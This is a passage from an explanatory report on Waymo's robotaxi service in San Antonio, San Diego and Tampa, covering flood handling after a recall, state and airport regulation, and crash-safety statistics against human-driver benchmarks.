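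Faster alerts address the problem in Atlanta, where the streets flooded before any official warning, but they would help less if a car had already reached the water. The routing change matters more for preventing a repeat of 20 April, when the car detected the flood and kept driving. If the software now turns the car around, or stops it where that is safe, Waymo has dealt with the main fault. The company did not say how much water the system can now recognise or how often it stops for a harmless puddle.

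### The San Francisco storm in November

There is little public evidence of how the San Antonio cars have handled heavy rain since September. The best indication of how Waymo's system now behaves comes from San Francisco, where a storm flooded streets on 18 November.

At about 10:20 that morning, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole Streets and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). Other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get past it, the San Francisco Chronicle reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

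Around the same time, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had been in a car for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over about ten times at flooded streets, and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. Another passenger, Amy Gutierrez, told the Chronicle that three specialists took half an hour to get her stopped car into the right-hand lane.

These cars made the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. They stopped for the water, which is much safer for the people inside, but they put other drivers at risk and held up traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists another car disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street but doesn't explain how that happened, so it may not have stopped in time. Human drivers also misjudged the floods, and firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars.

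The storm only partly tested the fault behind the recall, because the best-documented cases happened on city streets and the recall concerns faster roads. It showed that Waymo still has difficulty deciding when to pause service. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it paused service only at about 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking streets. When many cars stop at once, they also need help from the same remote staff, which may be why Frazer couldn't get through.

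ABC News reported that Waymo stopped service in advance on 23 November, partly because of unusually high tides. City officials had already asked people to avoid unnecessary travel.

### What should riders in Tampa expect?

Waymo should find Tampa's biggest storms easier to plan for than its smaller ones, because forecasters usually track a hurricane for days before it arrives. That gives the company time to clear its cars from the streets, as it did in San Francisco on 23 November. Parts of Tampa's service area, including Water Street and Westshore, are beside the bay, where a storm can push seawater onto the roads even without much local rain. Waymo has already closed a service partly because of high tides, so robotaxis may not be available to residents during an evacuation.

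Ordinary summer thunderstorms may be harder to handle than hurricanes. They can form within an hour or two on a hot afternoon and flood one neighbourhood while another stays dry. The Atlanta flood was more like one of these storms than a hurricane. Intense rain fell at rush hour, and water was on the streets before any official alert. Waymo's faster alerts should help, though the company would then have to choose between frequent short pauses and a greater risk of stranded cars.

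Since the recall covers both generations of the driving system, it applies to Tampa whichever model of car Waymo uses there. San Diego has much less rain, most of it in winter, so it will probably lose fewer days of service than Tampa or San Antonio. But its drivers and drains deal with heavy rain less often, and its coastal districts get the same high tides that contributed to the closure in San Francisco.

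Tampa's public rides began near the end of the summer rainy season, so the cars will not carry paying passengers through a full season of afternoon storms until summer 2027.

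## Who had to approve the service, on the streets and at the airport?

Texas, California and Florida decide at state level whether Waymo can carry passengers, so the city councils of San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could not make that decision. California required approval from two agencies, and one of them spent more than six months on the request that included San Diego. Texas now requires an authorisation, which the state must grant if the paperwork is complete. Florida requires no permit for driverless driving. Airports set their own terms in all three states.

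### What does the federal government check?

Federal law mainly covers how a vehicle is built, and state law covers how people use it. NHTSA writes national standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and it oversees recalls. States register vehicles, license drivers, write traffic law and set insurance requirements. This division is awkward for a robotaxi because Waymo's software is equipment and also does the driving.

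NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the agency steps in later if it finds a defect or a company reports one, as Waymo did after the April flood. The Jaguar has an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, so it can meet standards written for human drivers, and no federal official has to examine how well the software drives. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, whichever state they happen in.

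The agency is updating its standards for automated vehicles. On 6 May 2026 it sent a proposed rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. For now, the states decide whether to check how the vehicles drive before they carry passengers.

### How do the three states differ?

| | Texas | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
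| Permission for driverless driving | Department of Motor Vehicles | Department of Motor Vehicles | None needed |
| Permission for paid rides | Department of Licensing and Regulation | Public Utilities Commission | Ride-hailing law applies |
| Main evidence | The company's own written statements | Safety application and passenger safety plan | Federal vehicle certification and insurance |
| Traffic violations | Ticket goes to the authorisation holder | Police notice goes to the manufacturer | Driving system counts as the operator |
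| Power to suspend | Yes, after notice and time to fix the fault | Yes | No driverless permit to suspend |

#### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver to hold an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, so Waymo could not have broken it when it took its first San Antonio passengers in February or when its car drove into the flood in April.

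By the time passengers returned in September, Waymo needed the authorisation, and it appears to have it. TeslaMagz, a weak source, cites a CNBC report that state filings list 577 Waymo vehicles across Texas.

The ride-hailing side of the business needs a separate permit, which is valid throughout Texas. Since September 2025, the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies* has classified companies that arrange paid rides in automated vehicles as "transportation network companies", the same legal category as Uber and Lyft. They must explain how they calculate fares, offer an estimate before the ride and send a receipt afterwards.

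For the driverless authorisation, the company acknowledges in writing that each vehicle:

- can obey traffic law
- has a recording device
- complies with federal law
- can reach a stable stop if the driving system fails
- has a Texas registration and title
- carries enough insurance

The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to contact the company's staff, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, and how to move it off the road. The motor vehicle department must approve any complete application. The authorisation is free and never expires. The law does not require the department to test a car or look at crash data before approving an application.

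After that, the company has 30 days to report any material change to its statements or emergency plan. The law requires no regular reports on mileage, crashes or how often remote staff help the cars. After a collision, the company must follow the state's ordinary rules on stopping and reporting. Operating without an authorisation is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence.

The department can suspend an authorisation immediately if a company fails to update its documents, but it must follow a slower process if it decides that a car is dangerous. It must first send the company its evidence and allow a "reasonable period" to fix the fault. If the company fails to fix it, the department can issue a decision to suspend or restrict the authorisation. The company then has ten days to ask for a review, which the department must complete within another ten, and the suspension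 starts only after that. If the company appeals again and no hearing takes place within 60 days of the final decision, it automatically gets its authorisation back.

This procedure applies to driving that has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. According to its guidance, the department is unlikely to act on anything less serious. Since June, the public has been able to send the department safety complaints online, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

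A repeat of the April flood incident might well qualify, even if the car were empty, because the same mistake could drown a passenger. But the department would still have to give Waymo time to correct the fault. Waymo chose to stop in April. The Texas procedure would matter most if a company wanted to keep driving, and in that case it could be slow.

#### California

California requires more before a service starts. Its Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether automated vehicles can drive on public roads. A company must specify the conditions its system is designed to operate in, and the department must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The company needs a new approval before it expands into another area.

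The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether Waymo can charge passengers. It requires a passenger safety plan that explains how riders will find the right car, get out safely and reach staff during a trip, and what the company will do if someone threatens them. These measures must also work for riders with disabilities. Under *Resolution TL-19144*, which approved Waymo's first paid driverless service in 2023, the commission is to collect data throughout the programme.

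The state has stopped or restricted companies, most recently by banning Waymo from freeways this November. In October 2023 the motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

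#### Florida

Florida's traffic code allows fully autonomous vehicles to operate without a licensed human, on board or elsewhere (Florida Senate, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, 2024). A robotaxi service must follow the state's ride-hailing law, except for provisions that make sense only for human drivers, and must carry the required insurance. The cars also need certification under federal safety standards where federal law requires it.

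After Florida revised its rules in 2016, the law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that companies needed no further permit or approval from any state or local body to operate an autonomous vehicle. Florida therefore has no driverless permit to withdraw if something goes wrong. Police can still enforce traffic law and NHTSA can still act on a defect, but Waymo is the most likely to stop the Tampa service.

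The Florida law treats the driving system as the vehicle's operator. Unlike the Texas law, it does not specify which company should receive a ticket.

One legislator tried to tighten the rules this year with the Florida Legislature's *HB 1469* (2026), which would have barred autonomous vehicles from certain activities unless a licensed human was physically present. The bill died in a House subcommittee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026) page. That was almost six months before Waymo's first public rides in Tampa.

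Calling software the "operator" helps settle who broke a traffic rule, but who pays for an injury depends on the facts of the crash, ordinary injury law and the insurance. Since Waymo owns the cars and makes the driving system, an injured person would at least have an obvious company to claim against.

### How did San Diego get its last approval?

On 21 November 2025, California's motor vehicle department allowed Waymo to operate driverless vehicles in more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego, and approved the Ojai, Waymo's newer vehicle. Waymo still could not charge for driverless rides in San Diego, so on 28 January 2026 it asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

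Local opposition had started before then. On 19 November, the taxi committee of the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, discussed a formal protest (San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, 2025). On 15 January, the MTS board voted 12–1 to oppose driverless services without local oversight (Times of San Diego, 2026). It also decided to send protests to both state agencies and ask the governor and legislature to restore local control.

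Sean Elo-Rivera, the city councilman who chaired the taxi committee, told 10News that companies should not replace drivers unless local communities had a say. The City of San Diego's later statement, *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026), called for allowing driverless cars only on terms that reflected the community's values, rather than banning the technology.

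MTS protested to the commission that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks and disrupt buses, trolleys and transport for disabled passengers. It said a power cut in San Francisco had shown this risk the month before. MTS also objected that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that local governments had no authority over where the cars operated. The taxi committee filed its own protest, arguing that taxis already faced closer regulation than ride-hailing companies and that Waymo would widen the gap.

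Waymo's lawyer argued in its reply (2026) that neither protest challenged the completeness of the application or the quality of the safety plan. She wrote that the commission had already rejected local control, and that a request about one company was the wrong place to reopen the question. Waymo also noted that no other local agency in the new territory had protested, and that 29 letters from 111 organisations supported it. Supporters included groups for blind people, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce.

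Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission agreed with Waymo on the procedure. In their *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they explained that a protest could, for example, identify a serious error in the application or show that approval would break the law, but could not reargue policies the commission had already settled. They referred questions about safe driving to the motor vehicle department, and questions about taxis and local control to a separate rulemaking, in which the commission is reconsidering its policy on autonomous vehicles.

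The motor vehicle department was the right agency to consider the objection about trolley tracks, but it had approved Waymo for San Diego eight weeks before the MTS board voted to protest. MTS could still ask the department to reconsider.

The MTS protest may have had some effect anyway. On 1 May, commission staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions and how it kept children from riding alone. Waymo described its incident teams, its messages to riders and its checks for unaccompanied minors. Account holders in California must be at least 18. Staff did not say that the protest had prompted the question about disruptions, and they summarized Waymo's answer as covering rider and public safety, without mentioning trolley tracks.

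Staff approved the plan on 14 August, 198 days after Waymo's request. They took 42 days to approve its expansion to Los Angeles in 2024 and 54 days to approve its expansion to San José in 2025. The Los Angeles request also drew protests, so protests alone do not explain the longer wait. The latest request covered a new vehicle and a much larger area, 18 counties according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026).

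The approval allowed paid driverless rides from that day. Waymo told reporters that San Diego was its immediate focus (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*), and it carried its first public riders there 18 days later. The commission's rules allow some parties to request a review of a staff decision, but the approval stays in force in the meantime, so a request alone could not have delayed the launch.

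### What could San Antonio and Tampa decide?

Texas cities cannot license ride-hailing companies, limit their fleets, set their fares or charge them a special tax, so San Antonio could not impose these rules on Waymo. A separate provision of state law bars any local regulation of how automated vehicles operate.

San Antonio can still regulate traffic, as long as it treats ride-hailing cars like other vehicles. For example, it could close a road beside Salado Creek to everyone during a storm, but could not close it only to robotaxis. City police can enforce traffic law against Waymo's cars, and any ticket goes to the company.

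Tampa has even less room to regulate robotaxis. Florida bars local governments from imposing any tax, fee, for-hire requirement or "other requirement" on autonomous vehicles or the companies that operate them. Taxes and fees that apply to other vehicles can still apply to Waymo's, according to Florida's *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* of the 2019 bill that introduced these limits. So Tampa could charge a robotaxi the normal price for parking but could not create a fee only for robotaxis to pay for extra traffic officers.

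Cities can still make requests, as San Diego's accessibility board did in March. In a letter published by the City of San Diego (2026), the board called for a hotline for disabled riders, regular audits and a yearly report to the city council on complaints. It also wanted Waymo to prove that it met accessibility standards before operating on a large scale. The state's passenger safety plan addresses some of the same issues, but it gives the council no power to demand the report.

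### Should the state or the city decide?

The practical case for statewide rules is that car trips cross city boundaries. Waymo's first San Antonio zone included Alamo Heights, a small city with its own council. If each council could set its own fleet limits or permit conditions, a short ride from the Pearl could fall under two sets of rules. California's commission made this argument when it rejected an earlier San Francisco proposal for testing in partnership with local authorities, warning of a "patchwork of local regulations" and of giving cities a veto.

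San Diego's arrangements suggest that local control need not be that fragmented. MTS is a regional body that already regulates taxis, so it could presumably apply one set of robotaxi rules across several cities. That would avoid much of the patchwork of local rules, but a regional board could still veto the service. It might also have reason to protect the taxis it regulates and the buses it runs from a new competitor.

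The best argument for city control is that cities deal with the consequences when a car stops in the wrong place. If a robotaxi holds up a trolley for ten minutes, the passengers will complain to MTS, and a state official may never hear about it. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency and two other city bodies made a similar point in 2023, when they asked the commission to reconsider Waymo's first approval there. They objected that the approval set no limits on area, hours or fleet size, and did not require Waymo to report how often its cars obstructed streets.

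Supporters of state control can answer that the state already has agencies for these problems, and that residents elect state legislators as well as councillors. This answer is more convincing in California, where two agencies review a service before it starts, than in Texas or Florida. But even in California, the responsible department received the trolley objection after making its decision.

Cities have a stronger case for receiving information and having limited traffic powers than for a veto. A state could require companies to report every blocked trolley track and let the transit agency close certain streets to robotaxis during an emergency, without letting one city shut down a regional service. This would not satisfy people who want a local vote on whether to allow the cars, or who mainly worry about drivers' jobs.

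### Why is an airport a separate matter?

An airport controls its own terminal roads and kerbs, where space is limited and many companies want to collect passengers. It has to decide where cars wait, how long they can stop and what each company pays. Driverless cars add another problem, because there is no driver for a traffic officer to tell to move along.

Texas law lets an airport impose rules and a reasonable fee on ride-hailing companies, but forbids cities to do so on ordinary streets. The *TNC Operations Guide* from TDLR, the state's licensing department, confirms that an airport's rules must not conflict with state law. San Antonio's aviation department runs the city's airport, so the city could set conditions for Waymo pickups at the terminal.

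#### San Antonio International

The October announcement gave no new pickup point, so cars probably still pick up travellers in the ride-hailing area, as they did during the brief airport service in the spring.

Waymo did not mention a permit, a fee per trip or a limit on the number of cars in its announcement, and neither did Jesus Saenz, the city's director of airports, in the statement it included. The airport may well charge Waymo as it does other ride-hailing companies, but it is unclear how much, or whether riders pay that as a separate charge.

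Invited riders may already have regained airport trips in September, so it is unclear whether the October opening restored those trips or only ended the need for an invitation. Waymo quoted Saenz as calling the airport rides a "significant milestone", but neither Waymo nor Saenz described any change to the route, hours or pickup arrangements.

#### San Diego and Tampa

Waymo can open a city to everyone before it serves the airport. When it dropped the waitlist in Dallas in August, it was still testing its cars at the Dallas Love Field terminals and said only that service there would come "soon". San Diego and Tampa appear to be at an earlier stage, because the October announcement did not mention either city's airport.

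Waymo needed permission from San Diego's airport as well as the state's August approval to serve the airport, because California requires both for passenger carriers of its type. A separate regional authority runs San Diego International, so neither the city council nor MTS controls access. The MTS board asked for a ban on Waymo's cars there, according to Axios San Diego.

Tampa International also has its own authority. Florida law allows an airport to charge robotaxi companies reasonable fees, in line with what similar companies pay, and to choose where their cars wait and pick up passengers. It is less clear whether the airport could refuse them, because the law covers fees and locations but not bans. Unless Waymo announces an airport service, travellers in Tampa and San Diego should plan on another way to reach the terminal.

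## Are the cars safer than human drivers, and does the evidence cover these cities?

In the five cities where Waymo reports its crash record, its cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa are not among the five. The cars are probably safer than the average driver in these three cities too, but that inference rests on data from other places, and it is weaker for heavy rain than for ordinary driving.

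### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo publishes its crash record on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub and updates it about every three months. The latest release, from 24 September 2026, covers driving through June. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in the five cities by the end of June. A release covering July to September is probably due in late December.

Waymo estimates that its cars were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been (55 fewer crashes). It also estimates that they were in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle (357 fewer) and 82% fewer in which anyone reported an injury (841 fewer). The estimated reduction in injury crashes was 93% for those involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

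| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

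The miles for the five cities add up to the full 271.3 million, so the total excludes Waymo's driving in San Antonio before the April flood. San Diego and Tampa could not have been included because Waymo didn't start operating driverless cars there until after June.

Waymo adds a city to its comparison with human drivers only when it has enough miles there. Its release notes for June 2025 listed Atlanta's miles but did not compare them with human driving because there were too few (Waymo, 2025). Waymo added Atlanta to the comparison a year later, with 5.4 million miles (Waymo, 2026).

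### How does Waymo estimate what human drivers would have done?

A human benchmark is the estimated number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas as Waymo's cars. Waymo's researchers start by dividing the number of police-reported crashes in state records by the estimated miles people drove in the same counties. They count only passenger vehicles. They leave out freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the results don't measure how safe the cars are at 65 mph.

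The researchers count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

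NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. It does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported. That probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should in those two comparisons, since it has to report all such crashes.

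Human drivers also crash more often in dense districts than in quiet suburbs. Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy areas, so Waymo weights each part of a city in the benchmark by the share of its own miles driven there. It cannot do the same for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. If someone rear-ends a robotaxi at a red light and anyone is hurt, the crash counts against Waymo. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because the human figures, which are based on police records, also exclude such vehicles.

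### How many crashes lie behind the percentages?

Dividing each difference by its percentage gives the number of crashes Waymo expected from human drivers, and subtracting the difference from that number gives the crashes its own cars had.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |
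| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |

The 95% reduction in serious injuries therefore depends on about three crashes, probably two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. A count this small can vary a lot by chance. With three crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The count of three serious crashes may also be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report does, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%. That would still be a very good record, but the 82% reduction for injuries is more reliable because it is based on 183 crashes.

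Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and two injury crashes involving a single vehicle, against an expected 72. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these against an expected 169, and they made up almost half of all its injury crashes. A robotaxi has less control over whether the car behind hits it than over whether it hits the car ahead.

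### What did other studies find?

#### The peer-reviewed studies

Waymo's researchers have published their method and earlier results in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2024 study covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The September release largely supersedes both studies because it covers almost five times as many miles with much the same method, but the studies remain useful as evidence that the method has been peer reviewed.

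#### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that compared liability insurance claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. Liability claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police, and they more often involve crashes for which the insured driver may be responsible.

An early version of the study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A later version covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). Those were reductions of 88% and 92%, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. The study is now old and two injury claims are a small sample, but it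 reached a similar answer from separate records.

#### The insurers' independent study

The best check on Waymo's claims comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. For their preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that robotaxi companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company branding. They judged only 22% of 736 crashes reportable, counting doubtful cases as reportable.

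In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%, and it had 81% fewer injury crashes. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times.

The results varied more between cities than Waymo's did. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about the same as that of human drivers, but that figure comes from two crashes and means very little. The most likely explanation for the smaller reduction in San Francisco is that California's police records miss many crashes that damage only property, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, the reduction there was 76%.

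The cyclist results conflict more directly. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% higher. But their study included only three such crashes, and its estimate ranged from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's figure is better evidence because it is based on nine crashes where 65 were expected.

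#### What kinds of crash do robotaxis have?

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the share of crashes that belong to each type, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to classify NHTSA's crash descriptions from all robotaxi companies, then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes than of the human drivers' crashes, and so did single-vehicle crashes.

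The study compares each crash type's share of all crashes, so it cannot show that robotaxis crash less often. The model also identified the crash type correctly only 74% of the time. But the pattern matches Waymo's own results, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

### Objections to the comparison

#### Waymo wrote much of the evidence

Critics have called for more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners, Quartz reported, citing the Los Angeles Times. NHTSA also warns in its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* that the crash reports it receives may be incomplete or unverified.

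The IIHS study partly answers this objection, because Teoh and colleagues judged the crashes themselves and built their own benchmark. Waymo also publishes the data behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. But the researchers still had to use Waymo's mileage figures, since no law requires companies to publish them.

Only a very large error in the mileage would change the conclusion. At the benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have 183 crashes in about 49 million miles, which is less than a fifth of the distance Waymo reports.

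#### The average driver is a low bar

The figures for human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human driver a "way too low" safety bar in its headline about the IIHS study, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a robotaxi "safe". A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, professional driver needs a comparison with that kind of driver.

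Good data for comparing Waymo with ride-hailing drivers hardly exist. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but it covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says no public data on ride-hailing drivers yet cover enough kinds of crash. The insurance study did make a somewhat tougher comparison, with people driving recent car models, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

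If sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, which is only an assumption, they would have had about 512 over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had 183, which is 64% fewer. To match that record, human drivers would need less than a fifth of the average injury-crash rate.

#### The San Francisco benchmark may be too high

Human drivers in San Francisco account for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, although only 30% of the miles were driven there. Waymo puts the human rate in the city at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Correcting their figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's. The same correction makes their figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost identical to Waymo's.

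Most of the San Francisco gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues averaged the whole urban area, including its suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the crowded districts where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's approach makes sense, but its estimate depends heavily on this one adjustment. With the lower San Francisco figure, the reduction across all five cities would be about 71% instead of 82%.

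#### Many of the cars were empty

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but almost half the Waymos in the IIHS study's reportable crashes had nobody inside. Crashes involving driverless cars are less likely to injure someone than crashes involving human drivers, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of that difference.

Trips with no one in the car make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than the driving alone would justify. But Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its rate of crashes that set off an airbag is also 82% lower than that of human drivers, so empty cars cannot account for most of its advantage. Waymo does not publish separate mileage for trips with passengers, so its data don't show the risk to someone riding in the car.

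#### Deaths are too rare to measure

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven far enough. According to IIHS figures, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo could show a clearly lower rate only if it had been in no more than one.

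Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing each driver involved with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo built the simulation, and the simulated people could not do anything unexpected.

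#### The cars drive only on mapped urban roads

According to Quartz, the Los Angeles Times also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Matching the benchmark to the same areas and excluding freeways addresses much of this objection, but the results shouldn't be used to predict how the cars would do in the countryside.

Weather is harder to match between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo can stop its service when a storm is coming, while many people still have to drive home, and their crashes stay in the human figures. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. This difference in exposure to bad weather may not distort the results much in Phoenix or Los Angeles, where it seldom rains, but it matters for San Antonio and Tampa.

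### How many miles would a new city need?

Waymo's five-city benchmark works out to one serious crash per 4.7 million miles. If Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in a new city, how many miles would they have to drive there before luck became an unlikely explanation?

If human drivers would average *m* serious crashes over a given distance, the probability that they would have none is *e* to the power of −*m*, which falls to 5% when *m* is about three. At one serious crash per 4.7 million miles, human drivers would average three in about 14 million miles. Waymo would therefore need to drive roughly that far in a new city without a serious crash to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. One serious crash, even one that the Waymo did not cause, would raise the requirement to about 22 million miles.

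The 14 million is only an illustration, because benchmarks vary so much from city to city.

| Human benchmark borrowed from | Miles per serious crash (millions) | Miles needed with none (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2.6 | 8 |
| Atlanta | 4.5 | 14 |
| Austin | 5.9 | 18 |
| Los Angeles | 6.7 | 20 |
| Phoenix | 10 | 30 |

Waymo's data for Atlanta show 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, but the difference is not yet statistically significant. In June, Waymo reported no serious crashes there over a distance in which a typical driver would have had about 1.2. Drivers no better than average would have had a 30% chance of covering that distance without one. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and the chance of average drivers covering that longer distance without a serious crash is about 15%.

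With its present fleet, San Antonio would take much longer than Atlanta to reach 14 million miles. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 1,050 miles each, based on the 3,791 cars it had in May. At that rate, 50 cars in San Antonio would need about five years to get there, and 300 would need about ten months.

Injury rates could be compared sooner because injury crashes are much more common. Against the five-city benchmark, only one injury crash in 1.3 million miles would be enough to show a lower rate. A fleet of 50 cars could drive that far in about six months, so useful local evidence on injuries could arrive in 2027 if Waymo publishes the miles for each city.

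### Crash reports from San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa

Since June 2025, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has not required companies to report a crash with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage if another vehicle hit theirs. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis, republishes the companies' reports, including at least three from San Antonio's first period of passenger service.

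The most serious of the three happened late one evening in March. An oncoming car crossed the double yellow line as the Waymo entered an intersection on a green light, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The Waymo slowed and moved right, but the other car turned left and hit the Waymo's rear left side. Nobody reported an injury, but the Waymo had to be towed.

Platform Aeronaut describes two crashes from April. In one, a driver waiting behind a Waymo at a red light moved forward and bumped into it. In the other, a Waymo had just started moving in a queue when the SUV ahead reversed into it. Waymo filed both under the part of NHTSA's order for less serious crashes.

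Another driver appears to have caused each of these crashes, although Waymo wrote the descriptions. The crashes fit the pattern in the IIHS study, where other drivers hit Waymo's cars much more often than Waymo's cars hit them. Three crashes are far too few to calculate a useful rate, especially since Waymo has not said how many miles its cars drove in the city. None of Waymo's comparisons include the car that the April flood swept away.

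San Diego and Tampa have no comparable record. Jang's pricing study lists the places where Waymo's cars had crashed by April 2026 with the automated system driving, and neither city is among them. The NHTSA file used in Jang's crash-type study ended in August, just before the first public rides in both cities, so any crashes during those rides would appear only in later files.

### How far do the results carry over to new cities?

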